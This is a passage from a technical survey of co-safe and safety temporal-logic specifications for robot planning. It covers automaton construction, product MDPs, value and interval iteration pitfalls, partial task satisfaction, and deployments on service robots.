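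The needlessly complicated co-safe formulas outside the grammar may have no informative prefixes. Kupferman and Lampert prove that a fine automaton of size 2^O(n) exists for these formulas too. They take a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the formula, with k states of which m are accepting, and another for its negation, with l states. If a run of the first automaton on some prefix visits accepting states more than m·l times, the prefix must be good. If it were not, the second automaton could also run on the prefix, and the two runs would twice reach the same pair of states, with the first automaton in an accepting state. Repeating the labels between these two occurrences forever would produce a trace that satisfies both the formula and its negation. A fine automaton can therefore count visits to accepting states and accept when the counter is full. This takes k·(m·l + 1) states, but the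 automaton may accept much later than necessary.

Late acceptance does not change the satisfaction probability over infinite runs, since the automaton still eventually accepts every satisfying run. But if runs are cut off after a fixed number of steps, a run that has already satisfied the formula may count as a failure.

The saving from two exponentials to one helps when checking whether a system has any run that violates a safety formula, since a nondeterministic automaton is enough for that. It does not help with the usual methods for planning in an MDP, which need a deterministic automaton. A nondeterministic automaton may have to guess what comes next, which in an MDP depends on chance. Some formulas also have no small deterministic fine automaton. A deterministic fine automaton can be made tight without adding states, by also accepting in every state from which acceptance is inevitable,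 so the doubly exponential lower bound applies to it too.

### Translation tools and typical sizes

Designers rarely carry out progression by hand. Spot, an open-source library for LTL and automata, does it for them. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes Spot's web page, where a user can type a formula, see its automaton, look up its class in the safety–progress hierarchy and compare it with a second formula. If the two formulas differ, the page shows a trace that satisfies only one of them, which helps a designer check whether a shorter version of a formula is equivalent to the original.

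Since version 2.15, Spot has used progression for co-safe formulas, safety formulas and their Boolean combinations. Three propositions give 8 labels, and ten give 1,024. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) explains how Spot avoids going through them one at a time by storing each state's transitions as a decision diagram that tests one proposition after another. For "parcel held", the diagram tests d and then, if d is false, u, but never p.

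Spot then minimises the automaton by merging states that accept the same continuations. After merging, every good prefix of a co-safe formula leads to the accepting state, so the automaton is tight. Minimisation also identifies co-safe formulas that the grammar does not cover, because a formula is co-safe if its minimised automaton has only one accepting state and no run can leave it.

Duret-Lutz and colleagues tested the new method on 494 formulas. It was generally faster than Spot's previous method and two other translators, and minimisation added almost nothing to the running time. The previous method was faster on two families of formulas that researchers had designed to produce automata of doubly exponential size. These formulas combine co-safe and safety parts. For one family, at n = 3, Spot built an automaton with 7,559 states and minimised it to 6,207.

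Robot tasks usually lead to much smaller automata. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) observes that practical examples are typically simple, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The table gives the number of states in the smallest DFA for some common tasks, including any trap state.

| Task | States |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 2 |
| Reach the goal, keeping off the stairs until then | 3 |
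| Pick up the parcel and deliver it, keeping off the stairs until then | 4 |
| Visit k places in a fixed order | k + 1 |
| Visit k places in any order | 2^k |
| Reach the goal within K steps | K + 3 |

The automaton for the two-flag task of Kwon and colleagues has five states: one for each set of flags the robot may have collected, and a trap state for touching the yellow flag. The automaton grows quickly when a task has no fixed order. Visiting twenty places in any order requires more than a million states, though the formula is only a conjunction of twenty short parts.

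Translators can time out on larger specifications. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used Spot to translate finite-trace formulas from a synthesis competition, and 30 of 1,145 instances reached the 300-second limit while the program was still building automata.

The complete automaton is often unnecessary. A robot that visits twenty places passes through at most 21 of the million states, and a program can compute each state by progression when the robot reaches it. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a planner that builds the automaton only as far as the search requires. *LTL2Action* (2021) includes the current formula in the state that a learning agent observes, so that one agent can follow many instructions. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* argues that a single formula for the remaining requirements, like a single automaton state, hides much of how the robot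 is meeting the specification.

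## Computing the highest probability of satisfaction when the model is known

The automaton records progress on a task, and a Markov decision process (MDP) describes the possible outcomes of the robot's actions. A planner that knows every transition probability can combine the two into one model and look for the policy most likely to reach the automaton's accepting state. (Methods for uncertain transition probabilities extend the same calculation.) For the parcel robot, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. In larger models, software can produce badly wrong answers for numerical reasons unrelated to the logic.

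### The product MDP

Take an MDP with initial state s₀, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and labelling function L. Take also a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) for the formula, with initial state q₀ and transition function δ. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, define the product MDP as follows:

- Its states are the pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and a DFA state.
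- Its initial state is (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), because the automaton reads the first label before the robot moves.
- Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) with probability P(s′ | s, a).
- A pair is accepting if its DFA state is accepting.

The automaton does not restrict the robot's actions or add randomness, so every run of the MDP matches exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. The automaton reaches its accepting state on exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The highest probability of satisfying the formula in the MDP is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting pair in the product.

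The parcel robot's MDP has 14 states: the starting point, the place where it waits if the room is locked, the parcel room, nine places along the detour, the delivery point and the stairs. Combining these with the four DFA states gives 56 pairs, but the robot can reach only 14 of them. For example, it can't be at the starting point with the parcel already delivered. A program that builds the product outwards from the initial pair never creates the other 42.

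For larger tasks, the automaton can account for most of the computation. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the overall complexity as polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

### The Bellman equation

Write V(s, q) for the highest probability of reaching an accepting pair from (s, q). It is 1 if the pair is accepting, and 0 if no sequence of actions and outcomes leads to acceptance. For every other pair it satisfies the Bellman equation:

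V(s, q) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))

The sum is over all possible next states s′. The equation sets the value of a pair equal to the average value of the next pair under the best available action.

In the running example, the delivery point has value 1, and the stairs and the locked room have value 0. Each place on the detour has value 1, since the detour always ends in a delivery. In the parcel room, the corridor gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the detour gives 1, so the robot should take the detour and the value is 1. At the starting point the value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If the robot had to take the corridor, the parcel room would have value 0.9 and the starting point 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Listing all four runs gave the same probabilities earlier, but that method would be impractical in a building with thousands of states.

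The calculation went backwards through the task, from delivery to pick-up to start. Li and Fu (2019) generalize this procedure in *Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints*. They group DFA states that can reach one another and solve the groups in reverse order. Values in each group depend only on that group and on groups later in the task, so the planner needs to solve each group only once.

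### Why the policy needs so little memory

In the product, the probability of satisfying the formula from (s, q) does not depend on how the robot got there, because q records everything about the past that matters to the formula. Some optimal policy therefore assigns one fixed action to each pair. Lacerda and colleagues describe the DFA state as the policy's "mode". The robot stores the policy as a lookup table and updates q after each step.

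### Too many solutions

Suppose a robot stands at a door and can either wait, which leaves it where it is, or go, which succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in permanent failure. The Bellman equation for its value is

V = max(V, 0.5)

Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves this equation. For example, 0.7 is a solution because waiting is worth 0.7 now if it will be worth 0.7 at the next step, even though a robot that only waits makes no progress. The correct value is 0.5, the least solution. The correct value is also the least solution in general, and Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, point out that a textbook theorem gets this wrong.

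Correct values are not enough to determine an optimal policy. At V = 0.5, waiting and going both attain the maximum in the equation, but the robot can succeed only if it eventually goes. A planner that breaks such ties arbitrarily can return a policy that always waits, even if it computed the value exactly.

The trouble comes from end components. An end component is a set of states, with chosen actions that never lead outside the set and let the robot get from any state in it to any other. The state where the robot waits forms an end component by itself, and so do two hallways that the robot can walk back and forth between. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest end components by deleting every action that might leave the current set of states, splitting what remains into groups whose states can all reach one another, and repeating this within each group until nothing changes. End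 components are mostly a nuisance in co-safe planning, though planners for an endless patrol need them to find out where the robot can keep patrolling.

To make the solution unique, Haddad and Monmege merge each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. A component with no exit counts as failure unless it is the goal. The merging does not change the highest probability of success, because a robot inside an end component can reach any of its exits with probability 1. In the example, "wait" disappears and the equation becomes V = 0.5. Haddad and Monmege prove that the Bellman equation of the merged model always has exactly one solution, because every policy now ends in success or failure with probability 1.

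Linear programming finds the least solution directly. The planner introduces a variable x for each state, sets it to 1 at the goal, and minimises the sum of all the variables subject to

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for every state s and action a

with all variables between 0 and 1. For the robot at the door the constraints are x ≥ x and x ≥ 0.5, so minimising gives 0.5. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, describe this as the only polynomial-time approach they know of.

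Policy iteration, a third classical method, starts with any policy, computes its values, and switches to better actions until no switch improves them. If the parcel robot's initial policy takes the corridor, the method computes a value of 0.9 for the parcel room, switches to the detour, which has a value of 1, and stops. The number of rounds is exponential in the worst case.

### Stopping too early

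Most tools use value iteration because it scales well. It starts with the value 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After n rounds, each value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. The values never decrease, and they approach the equation's least solution from below.

For the parcel robot, the value of the starting point becomes 0.72 after two rounds, when the corridor route first contributes to it, and stays there until round 11, when the detour raises it to 0.8. A program that checked only this value would stop at round 3 with the wrong probability and the wrong route. Real programs compare the values of all states. Here the values along the detour keep changing in the meantime, so these programs would continue and get the right answer.

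A small change between rounds of value iteration does not always mean that the values are close to the true probabilities. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.001 at each push, and a robot can push as often as it likes, so it eventually gets through with probability 1. Value iteration gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001999 after two. A program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 would stop after the second round and report about 0.002. It would need 6,905 rounds to come within 0.001 of the true probability.

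Many tools first identify the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1 by checking which transitions are possible. That check would give the correct value in this example. But if each push also had a 0.001 chance of jamming the door for good, the true value would be 0.5, which the check can't determine, and value iteration would still stop at about 0.002.

Haddad and Monmege found the same behaviour in PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems. They used a chain of 21 states with the start in the middle. To reach either end, the system must make ten moves in a row in the same direction, and at each move after the first it has an even chance of being sent back to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches the left end with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM reported that the calculation had converged after 10 rounds and returned 0.00098. When it measured change relative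 to the current value, it reported convergence after 780 rounds and returned 0.198.

Value iteration in exact arithmetic never overstates the probability, so its result is enough for a planner that only needs a lower bound. But a value that is far too low can lead the planner to choose a poor policy or reject a good one. And if the value is the probability that a robot does something dangerous, an underestimate makes the robot appear safer than it is.

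### Bounding the value from both sides

Until the mid-2010s, nobody had a stopping rule for these problems that guaranteed the result, and *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the model checkers of that period as relying on best-effort solutions. Interval iteration provides such a rule by running value iteration twice in parallel, once from below as before and once from above, starting with 1 everywhere except at failure. After n rounds, the lower value is the highest probability of having succeeded by then, and the upper value is the highest probability of not yet having failed. The true probability lies between them, and the program stops when they are close enough.

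For the door that may jam, the gap between the two bounds after n rounds is 0.998ⁿ. It falls below 0.001 after 3,451 rounds, with one bound on each side of 0.5. On the 21-state chain, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

The method depends on merging end components first. For the robot that can wait or go, the upper value starts at 1 and stays at max(1, 0.5) = 1 for ever, so the gap never closes. In the merged model it always closes, though perhaps slowly. Let η be the smallest transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which the robot has some chance of finishing or failing, wherever it is and whatever it does. Haddad and Monmege prove that a gap of ε takes at most

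I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

rounds. For the chain, with η = 0.5 and I = 10, the bound is 70,710 rounds. It grows exponentially with I.

Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound instead of starting it at 1. It runs ordinary value iteration for a while, guesses values slightly above the result, and applies a Bellman update to them. If the update raises none of the guessed values, they are all true upper bounds, because the correct probabilities are the least solution of the Bellman equations. Hartmanns and colleagues compared many algorithms on three sets of benchmarks and consider value iteration, including this variant, a sensible default.

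Rounding is a separate source of error. Hartmanns and colleagues extended the chain with a shortcut that lets the system jump from any state to the end of its half of the chain, where it is equally likely to end up at the goal or at failure. The best policy mostly avoids the shortcut and succeeds with probability 2/3. They then lengthened the chain to find where the software failed. Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but the nine linear-programming solvers they tested with ordinary floating-point numbers were correct only up to 18 to 34 steps, depending on the solver, and policy iteration only up to 20. On longer chains, both methods returned about 1/2 instead of 2/3. Exact fractions gave the right answer but took longer. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) address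 both problems with a program they proved correct, including its rounding.

These chains are artificial, and typical robot tasks cause the software much less trouble. But Baier, Klein and colleagues note in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that errors from value iteration can reach several orders of magnitude. Anyone relying on a computed probability should therefore find out which stopping rule the software used.

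### Adding tasks while the robot is working

Service robots rarely receive all their tasks in advance. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2014), in *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, let users add co-safe tasks while the robot is carrying out others. The product state has the form (s, q₁, …, qₙ), with one automaton state per task. When a new task arrives, the planner takes the current product state as the new initial state, adds the new task's automaton, and computes a policy for all the tasks together, which preserves progress on the earlier tasks. Finished tasks need no special treatment because their automata can never leave the accepting state and so no longer add to the number of reachable states.

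This was tested on a Scitos A5 robot in a public area of the computer science building at the University of Birmingham. The map had 20 places, and moves could go wrong. Driving from place 13 to place 11, for instance, succeeded with probability 0.85 and otherwise ended at place 12 or 14. The robot's first task was to visit places 3 and 18. After visiting 3, it was heading to 18 when it received a second task, to visit 9 and then 14. It had just left 9, so it turned back. At 14 it received a third task, to reach place 0 without passing through 8. On the last leg an obstacle diverted it to place 12, but the policy already contained an action for that place, so the robot continued without replanning.

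| Task added | Product states | Transitions | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 3 and 18 in any order | 75 | 215 | 0.05 s |
| Visit 9, then 14 | 110 | 314 | 0.06 s |
| Reach 0, avoiding 8 until then | 110 | 316 | 0.06 s |
| All three from the start | 394 | 1,160 | 0.29 s |

This planner minimises the expected cost of finishing, here the distance travelled, and assumes that the robot can complete all its tasks. A run that never finishes has infinite cost. The parcel robot fails at least one time in five under every policy, so the expected cost is always infinite and the planner can't rank the detour against the corridor.

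### Doing as much as possible of a task that may fail

Maximising the probability of success solves that problem but leaves another. Suppose a robot has to check every office in a building and finds one of them locked. The task has failed, every action now has the same probability of success, namely zero, and a planner that looks only at this number has no reason to send the robot to the remaining offices. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, therefore rank policies by three criteria in strict order:

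1. the probability of completing the task;
2. the expected progress towards completion;
3. the expected cost up to the point where no further progress is possible.

A lower criterion only breaks ties between policies that do equally well on the criteria above it. The order matters because each lower criterion leads to bad behaviour when used alone. A robot that only maximised progress might choose a route that always gets it close to completing the task but never completes it. A robot that only minimised cost might make the task impossible as quickly as it could, because it would then have nothing left to do.

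To measure progress, the authors give each DFA state q a distance d(q) from acceptance. The distance is 0 for the accepting state and a fixed large number for states that cannot lead to it. Otherwise it is

d(q) = min over next states q′ of [ d(q′) + h(q, q′) ]

where h(q, q′) is the difficulty of moving from q to q′. Let n(q, q′) be the number of labels that cause this move. The 2015 paper sets h = 1/n, on the assumption that a move is easier if more labels cause it. The 2019 paper uses h = log₂(2^k / n) instead, where k is the number of atomic propositions and 2^k the number of possible labels.

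For the task of visiting three rooms in any order, the older definition gives distances of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 after the robot has visited zero, one, two and three rooms, so the first visit reduces the distance by twice as much as the second. The newer definition gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, the number of rooms left.

Moving from q to q′ earns progress of d(q) − d(q′) if this difference is positive and the automaton can never return from q′ to q. The second condition keeps the total progress of any run finite. Without it, the robot that must dry itself before reaching its goal could collect progress forever by repeatedly getting wet and drying off.

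The distance depends only on the automaton, not on the building. This is deliberate, because once a door is locked, the distance to acceptance in the product is infinite, and only the automaton distance still distinguishes finishing two rooms from finishing one. In the parcel task, however, the state "no parcel" has distance 2 because the automaton has a short cut for picking up and delivering in a single step, which is not possible anywhere in the building. The only route the robot can take has a total difficulty of 4. The measure also treats all rooms alike, so a designer cannot give one office more weight than another.

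The strict ranking rightly makes the parcel robot take the detour, but it would also make the robot take a detour of ten thousand steps to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of ending up on the stairs. A designer who finds this excessive could set a minimum probability of success and minimise cost subject to it, or allow a little slack in the first criterion. Lacerda and colleagues consider slack easy to add but expect it to make little difference in their setting.

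To compute a policy, the planner first removes the states of the product from which no further progress is possible, which keeps expected costs finite. The 2015 method then solves three optimisation problems in sequence, using the earlier results as constraints on each later problem. The 2019 method replaces these with a "nested" value iteration, which stores three numbers for each state and uses the second and third only to break ties. This algorithm computes no upper bounds, so it has no safeguard against stopping too early.

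### The six-room simulation

A test of the method used a simulated office floor with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them and avoid a fire exit until it had done so. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and the robot could find out whether a door was open only by going to it. The direct way out of the robot's starting place led to the fire exit with probability 0.2.

The computed policy takes a longer route instead of the direct one. It completes the task with probability 0.729, and no policy could do better because this is the probability that all three doors are open (0.9³). When the robot finds a closed door, it goes on to the nearest room it hasn't visited. In the 2019 version, it takes 17.27 seconds on average, with successful runs averaging 18.27 seconds and failed runs 14.58. Failed runs are shorter because a robot that can't enter a room has less to do.

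The 2015 planner took about nine minutes to find this policy and spent nearly all of that time on the second and third criteria. Finding the maximum probability took about one second. The nested algorithm removed most of the extra time and was noticeably slower than maximising probability alone only in the largest models.

The paper also compares it with "weighted skipping", in which the designer sets a penalty for ignoring each part of the task. That method can express preferences between rooms and allow the robot to enter a forbidden area if it can't reach the goal otherwise. Weighted skipping found the same policy here, but its product has to include every combination of omissions. It ran out of memory when the building had eight rooms, or when the robot had to visit five of the six rooms in the original building.

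In these tests the automaton was tiny compared with the model of the building. Each state of that model includes whether every door is open, closed or not yet checked, so six doors multiply the number of states by 3⁶ = 729. For this kind of work, the number of doors is a bigger problem than the doubly exponential growth of the automaton.

### Robots in offices and a care home

Lacerda and colleagues used the approach on mobile robots in STRANDS, a European research project on long-running service robots. The robots worked at sites including an elder-care home in Vienna and offices in two English towns, for up to four months at a time and more than eight months in total.

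The largest site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, with more than 2,000 square metres of floor, 94 places on the map and four doors that somebody had to hold open for the robot. One task there was a real parcel delivery. The robot went to the sender, waited for an object to appear in its basket, and took it to the recipient. If the recipient did not collect it, the robot brought it back. Finally it had to go and stand somewhere out of the way, because otherwise it remained awkwardly next to the last person it had dealt with. The formula was

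F ((nothing handed over ∨ delivered ∨ returned) ∧ F parked)

The model had 10,976 states and the product had 16,672. Building the model, solving it and turning the result into instructions for the robot took less than seven seconds in all, which was fast enough to plan each job when it came in.

A run satisfies the formula even if the sender never turns up. That is reasonable for judging the robot, which can't force anyone to send a parcel, but a satisfaction probability of 0.95 would not mean that 95 percent of parcels arrive.

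The numbers in the model came from the robot's records of how often each move succeeded and how long it took. A separate program used these records to predict the figures for a given time of day. In an illustrative example, the robot gets stuck in a stretch of corridor near a staff kitchen with probability 0.1 in the morning and 0.4 at lunchtime. The planner treats the prediction for one moment as exact and as valid for the whole job. The 2019 paper reports how long the robots ran and how quickly they planned, but it does not compare how often they completed their tasks with the probabilities the planner had computed.

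## How co-safe specifications compare with invariance and other safety specifications

The planner in the previous section searches for the policy most likely to reach a set of states, but safety engineers usually want a system to stay out of a set of states. For example, a car must not leave its lane, and a robot must not roll onto the stairs. Safety formulas express such requirements, and the simplest is the invariant G safe. Reaching and avoiding are closely related mathematically, but they differ in what an observer can check, what happens over long runs, and which errors are dangerous.

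### Two sides of one probability

Every run satisfies either φ or ¬φ and never both, so under any policy π

Pr_π(φ) = 1 − Pr_π(¬φ)

A policy that maximises the probability of φ therefore minimises the probability of ¬φ, and

max over π of Pr_π(φ) = 1 − min over π of Pr_π(¬φ)

If φ is co-safe, then ¬φ is a safety formula. In the parcel task, the detour policy attains both the highest probability of success, 0.8, and the lowest probability of violation, 0.2.

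Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, prove that the highest probability of entering a set is one minus the lowest probability of staying outside it, and that the lowest probability of entering is one minus the highest probability of staying outside. Their proof covers systems with continuous states and a finite time horizon. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the same two equations for MDPs, with or without a time limit.

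A planner for co-safe tasks computes the highest probability of entering the goal states, whereas a designer who wants safety needs the lowest probability of entering the unsafe ones. If the parcel robot can choose only between its two routes, its probability of ending up on the stairs is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the corridor and 0 on the detour. The best policy therefore stays off the stairs with probability 1 and the worst with probability 0.92. The worst policy's figure is also useful because it is a lower bound for every policy, including one that a learning algorithm has barely begun to train.

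### Turning any safety formula into an invariant

Some safety formulas depend on the past. Suppose a robot may enter an office (o), but never once it has been in water (w):

G (w → G ¬o)

A floor plan can't show which cells are forbidden, because the robot may enter the office when dry but not when wet. The formula's negation, F (w ∧ F o), is co-safe, and its DFA has the states "dry", "wet" and "violated". In the product of the building and this DFA, the robot satisfies the original formula exactly when it never enters a pair containing "violated", which is the invariant G ¬violated.

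The same construction works for every safety formula φ, because every violating trace has a bad prefix and the DFA for ¬φ accepts it. Kupferman and Vardi use it to simplify verification by reducing it to an invariant check. A program can check an invariant by exploring the states reachable from the start or by working backwards from the violating states. General LTL verification requires searching for a cycle that the system could repeat forever. When the program represents sets of states symbolically, that search needs a nested fixed-point computation, which is often infeasible. If the system fails the invariant check, the engineer also gets a finite error trace, which is often more helpful than an infinite one.

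### Least and greatest solutions

Write W(s) for the highest probability of staying safe for ever from state s. It is 0 in unsafe states, and everywhere else

W(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′)

Apart from the fixed values, this is the same as the Bellman equation for reaching a goal, and it can also have many solutions. Setting every value to 0 always solves the safety equation. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting every value to 1 always solves the equation for reaching, unless the states that cannot reach the goal are first set to 0. The true probabilities are the least solution for reaching and the greatest solution for safety.

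The robot from the previous section that can wait at a door or go through it shows the difference. Going succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in permanent failure. Whether the designer asks for F success or G ¬failed, the equation at the door is

V = max(V, 0.5)

Its least solution, 0.5, is the best chance of getting through. Its greatest solution, 1, is the best chance of never failing, which the robot achieves by waiting forever.

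In a safety problem, a policy that always picks an action with the highest value is optimal, provided the values are correct. For reaching a goal, the same greedy rule can produce a robot that always waits. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for "until" specifications, where a greedy policy may postpone completion indefinitely even with an optimal value function. They avoid it by using policies that also take past states into account.

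Value iteration for safety starts at 1 in the safe states and works downwards. After n rounds, each value is the highest probability of staying safe for n steps. Stopping too early therefore overstates the chance of staying safe, whereas it understates the chance of completing a task. Suppose a robot runs a 0.001 risk of leaving the safe states at every step, whatever it does. The value is 0.999 after one round and about 0.998 after two. A program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 would report 0.998, although the true probability of staying safe forever is 0.

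### What a finite observation can settle

A monitor is a program that checks whether a run satisfies a formula. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define one that, after each label, outputs "true" if it has read a good prefix, "false" if it has read a bad prefix, and "?" otherwise. Once it outputs "true" or "false", the verdict cannot change.

For F goal, the monitor outputs "?" until the robot reaches the goal and "true" from then on. It can never output "false", because the robot might still arrive. For G safe, it outputs "?" until something unsafe happens and then "false". It would need an infinitely long observation to confirm the formula, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out. For ¬unsafe U goal, it outputs "true" if the robot reaches the goal before anything unsafe happens, and "false" if something unsafe happens first. If neither happens, it keeps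 outputting "?".

In the notes, a formula is monitorable if every finite observation has some continuation that leads to a verdict. All co-safe formulas are monitorable because any prefix that isn't already bad has a continuation that satisfies the formula, and that continuation contains a good prefix. All safety formulas are monitorable too, by the same argument with good and bad swapped. Endless patrol, G F office, is not monitorable because no finite observation can confirm or refute it.

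A monitor with a model of the system can sometimes decide earlier. In the parcel robot's building, a run begins with two empty labels only if the room is locked, so such a monitor can output "false" for F d at step 1.

These differences affect how an engineer should read test logs. If a test stops at step 500, a completed delivery counts as a success regardless of what would have happened next, but staying off the stairs until then doesn't show that the run would have remained safe.

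### Behaviour over long runs

Suppose an event has a 0.001 chance of happening at each step, independently of the past. In the middle column of the table, the event is reaching the goal, and in the right-hand column it is a safety violation.

| Steps | Probability that the goal has been reached | Probability that no violation has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
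| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

A policy that has a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal at every step satisfies F goal with probability 1, even if that chance is small. For the same reason, any fixed positive risk of leaving the safe set at every step, however small, means the policy violates G safe with probability 1.

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Mestres, Werner and colleagues show that a controller that keeps the risk of leaving the safe set at each step to at most δ stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. Guaranteeing a 99 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps with this bound requires a δ of about one in 100,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, and the same guarantee for that hour requires a δ of about one in 3.6 million. Mestres and colleagues note that if the random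 disturbances are unbounded, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 under any controller. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives the same reason for studying the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps.

Safety under persistent noise is therefore usually stated for a finite horizon, and "stay safe for H steps" is co-safe as well as safe. The horizon is an essential part of such a guarantee because a robot with a 99 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps has only about a 90 percent chance of staying safe for 10,000 if the risk per step stays the same.

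The link between finite-horizon safety and reaching also appears in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control theory method that plans against the worst possible disturbance. It gives each run a score that is positive if the run succeeds. For a reaching task, the score is the maximum over time of a function that is positive at the target, while for an avoidance task it is the minimum over time of a function that is positive where the system is safe. The usual "reach-avoid" task, reaching a target while respecting a constraint until then, cannot express pure avoidance. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) also counts a run as successful if it respects the constraint throughout and is in a chosen set at the final time. If there is no other target and the chosen set is the safe region, the task is only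 to stay safe until the end.

Safety does not always decay to zero, because some systems can get to a place where the risk stops. In an MDP with finitely many states, let K be the set of safe states from which some policy stays safe for ever with probability 1. Then

max over π of Pr_π(G safe) = max over π of Pr_π(safe U K)

This is because a run that stays safe forever ends up, with probability 1, in an end component without unsafe states, and every such end component lies inside K. Once in K, the robot can stay safe. A planner can therefore treat unlimited safety as the task of reaching K without entering an unsafe state first. To find K, it starts with all safe states and repeatedly deletes those where every action might lead outside the remaining set. Unlike an ordinary co-safe formula, safe U K depends on the model, because K does.

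### Bad ways to satisfy a formula

A parcel robot that never moves satisfies G ¬u with probability 1. Doing nothing satisfies many invariants, though not those for an aircraft in flight. Satisfying a safety formula is therefore little evidence that a robot is useful.

A co-safe formula places no limits on what a robot does after completing its task. In the product MDP, every action has value 1 once the automaton has accepted, so a planner can choose any of them. A policy that delivers the parcel and then falls down the stairs has the same satisfaction probability as one that delivers and parks. Adding "then park" to the formula, as Lacerda and colleagues did for their office robot, still leaves the robot's behavior after parking unconstrained. The plain task F d also allows any harm on the way to the delivery point.

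A violated invariant, like a failed co-safe task, no longer guides the robot. Once the robot has touched the stairs, G ¬u stays violated even if the robot gets off. A designer who wants to limit the damage can penalize each time step the robot spends on the stairs and keep the expected total penalty low.

### Reaching the goal and staying safe for ever

Designers often want both a completed task and permanent safety:

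F goal ∧ G safe

This formula is not co-safe, for the same reason that the parcel task with a permanent ban on the stairs is not. It isn't a safety formula either, because a run that stays safe but never reaches the goal violates it without having a bad prefix. It belongs to the obligation class, and a monitor can refute it but never confirm it.

Requiring permanent safety can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can deliver to a front door or a back door. It reaches the front door with probability 0.95 and the back door with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends up on the stairs. The back door is on level ground. The front door is on a ramp that the robot cannot leave, and at every later step the robot slides onto the stairs with probability 0.001. For ¬u U d, the front door is better. For F d ∧ G ¬u, the probability of success is 0 at the front door and 0.9 at the back door. If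 the robot has to stay off the stairs for only n steps after delivery, the front door's probability is 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ, which is better than the back door's up to n = 54.

To solve such a problem in a finite MDP, a planner can again compute the set K, this time in the product MDP, and keep only the states in which the task is complete. It then maximises the probability of reaching this smaller set without doing anything unsafe first. The resulting policy tries to reach the set, then stays safe there.

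Some papers use the same formula with a weaker requirement. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) considers specifications of the form G safe ∧ φ, but a run succeeds if some prefix satisfies the formula within T steps. "Always" then applies only until the end of that prefix, so a delivery to the front door would count as a success regardless of what happened afterward.

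*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018) considers a team of robots with a set of co-safe tasks and one safety formula that every robot must obey. Each formula has its own DFA, and the DFA for the safety formula accepts every prefix that is not bad. The planner maximises the probability of reaching the accepting states of the task automata while remaining in those of the safety automaton. Such a calculation covers safety only until the robots complete their tasks, unless the target also requires that they can stay safe afterwards.

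### Setting separate requirements for the task and for safety

A single formula such as F goal ∧ G safe gives only one probability, which does not distinguish a harmless failure from a dangerous one. Designers can instead set a minimum probability of safety and look for the policy most likely to complete the task while meeting that minimum.

Suppose the detour is closed, so that a robot in the parcel room can either stay there or take the corridor. If it stays, it delivers with probability 0 and keeps off the stairs with probability 1. If it takes the corridor, these probabilities are 0.72 and 0.92. When the probability of keeping off the stairs must be at least 0.96, the robot cannot always take the corridor, but it can toss a fair coin once, taking the corridor on heads and staying on tails. It then delivers with probability 0.36 and keeps off the stairs with probability 0.96. No other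 policy that meets the safety limit delivers with higher probability. A planner with two requirements may therefore need to randomise, which is never necessary when it maximises the probability of a single co-safe formula.

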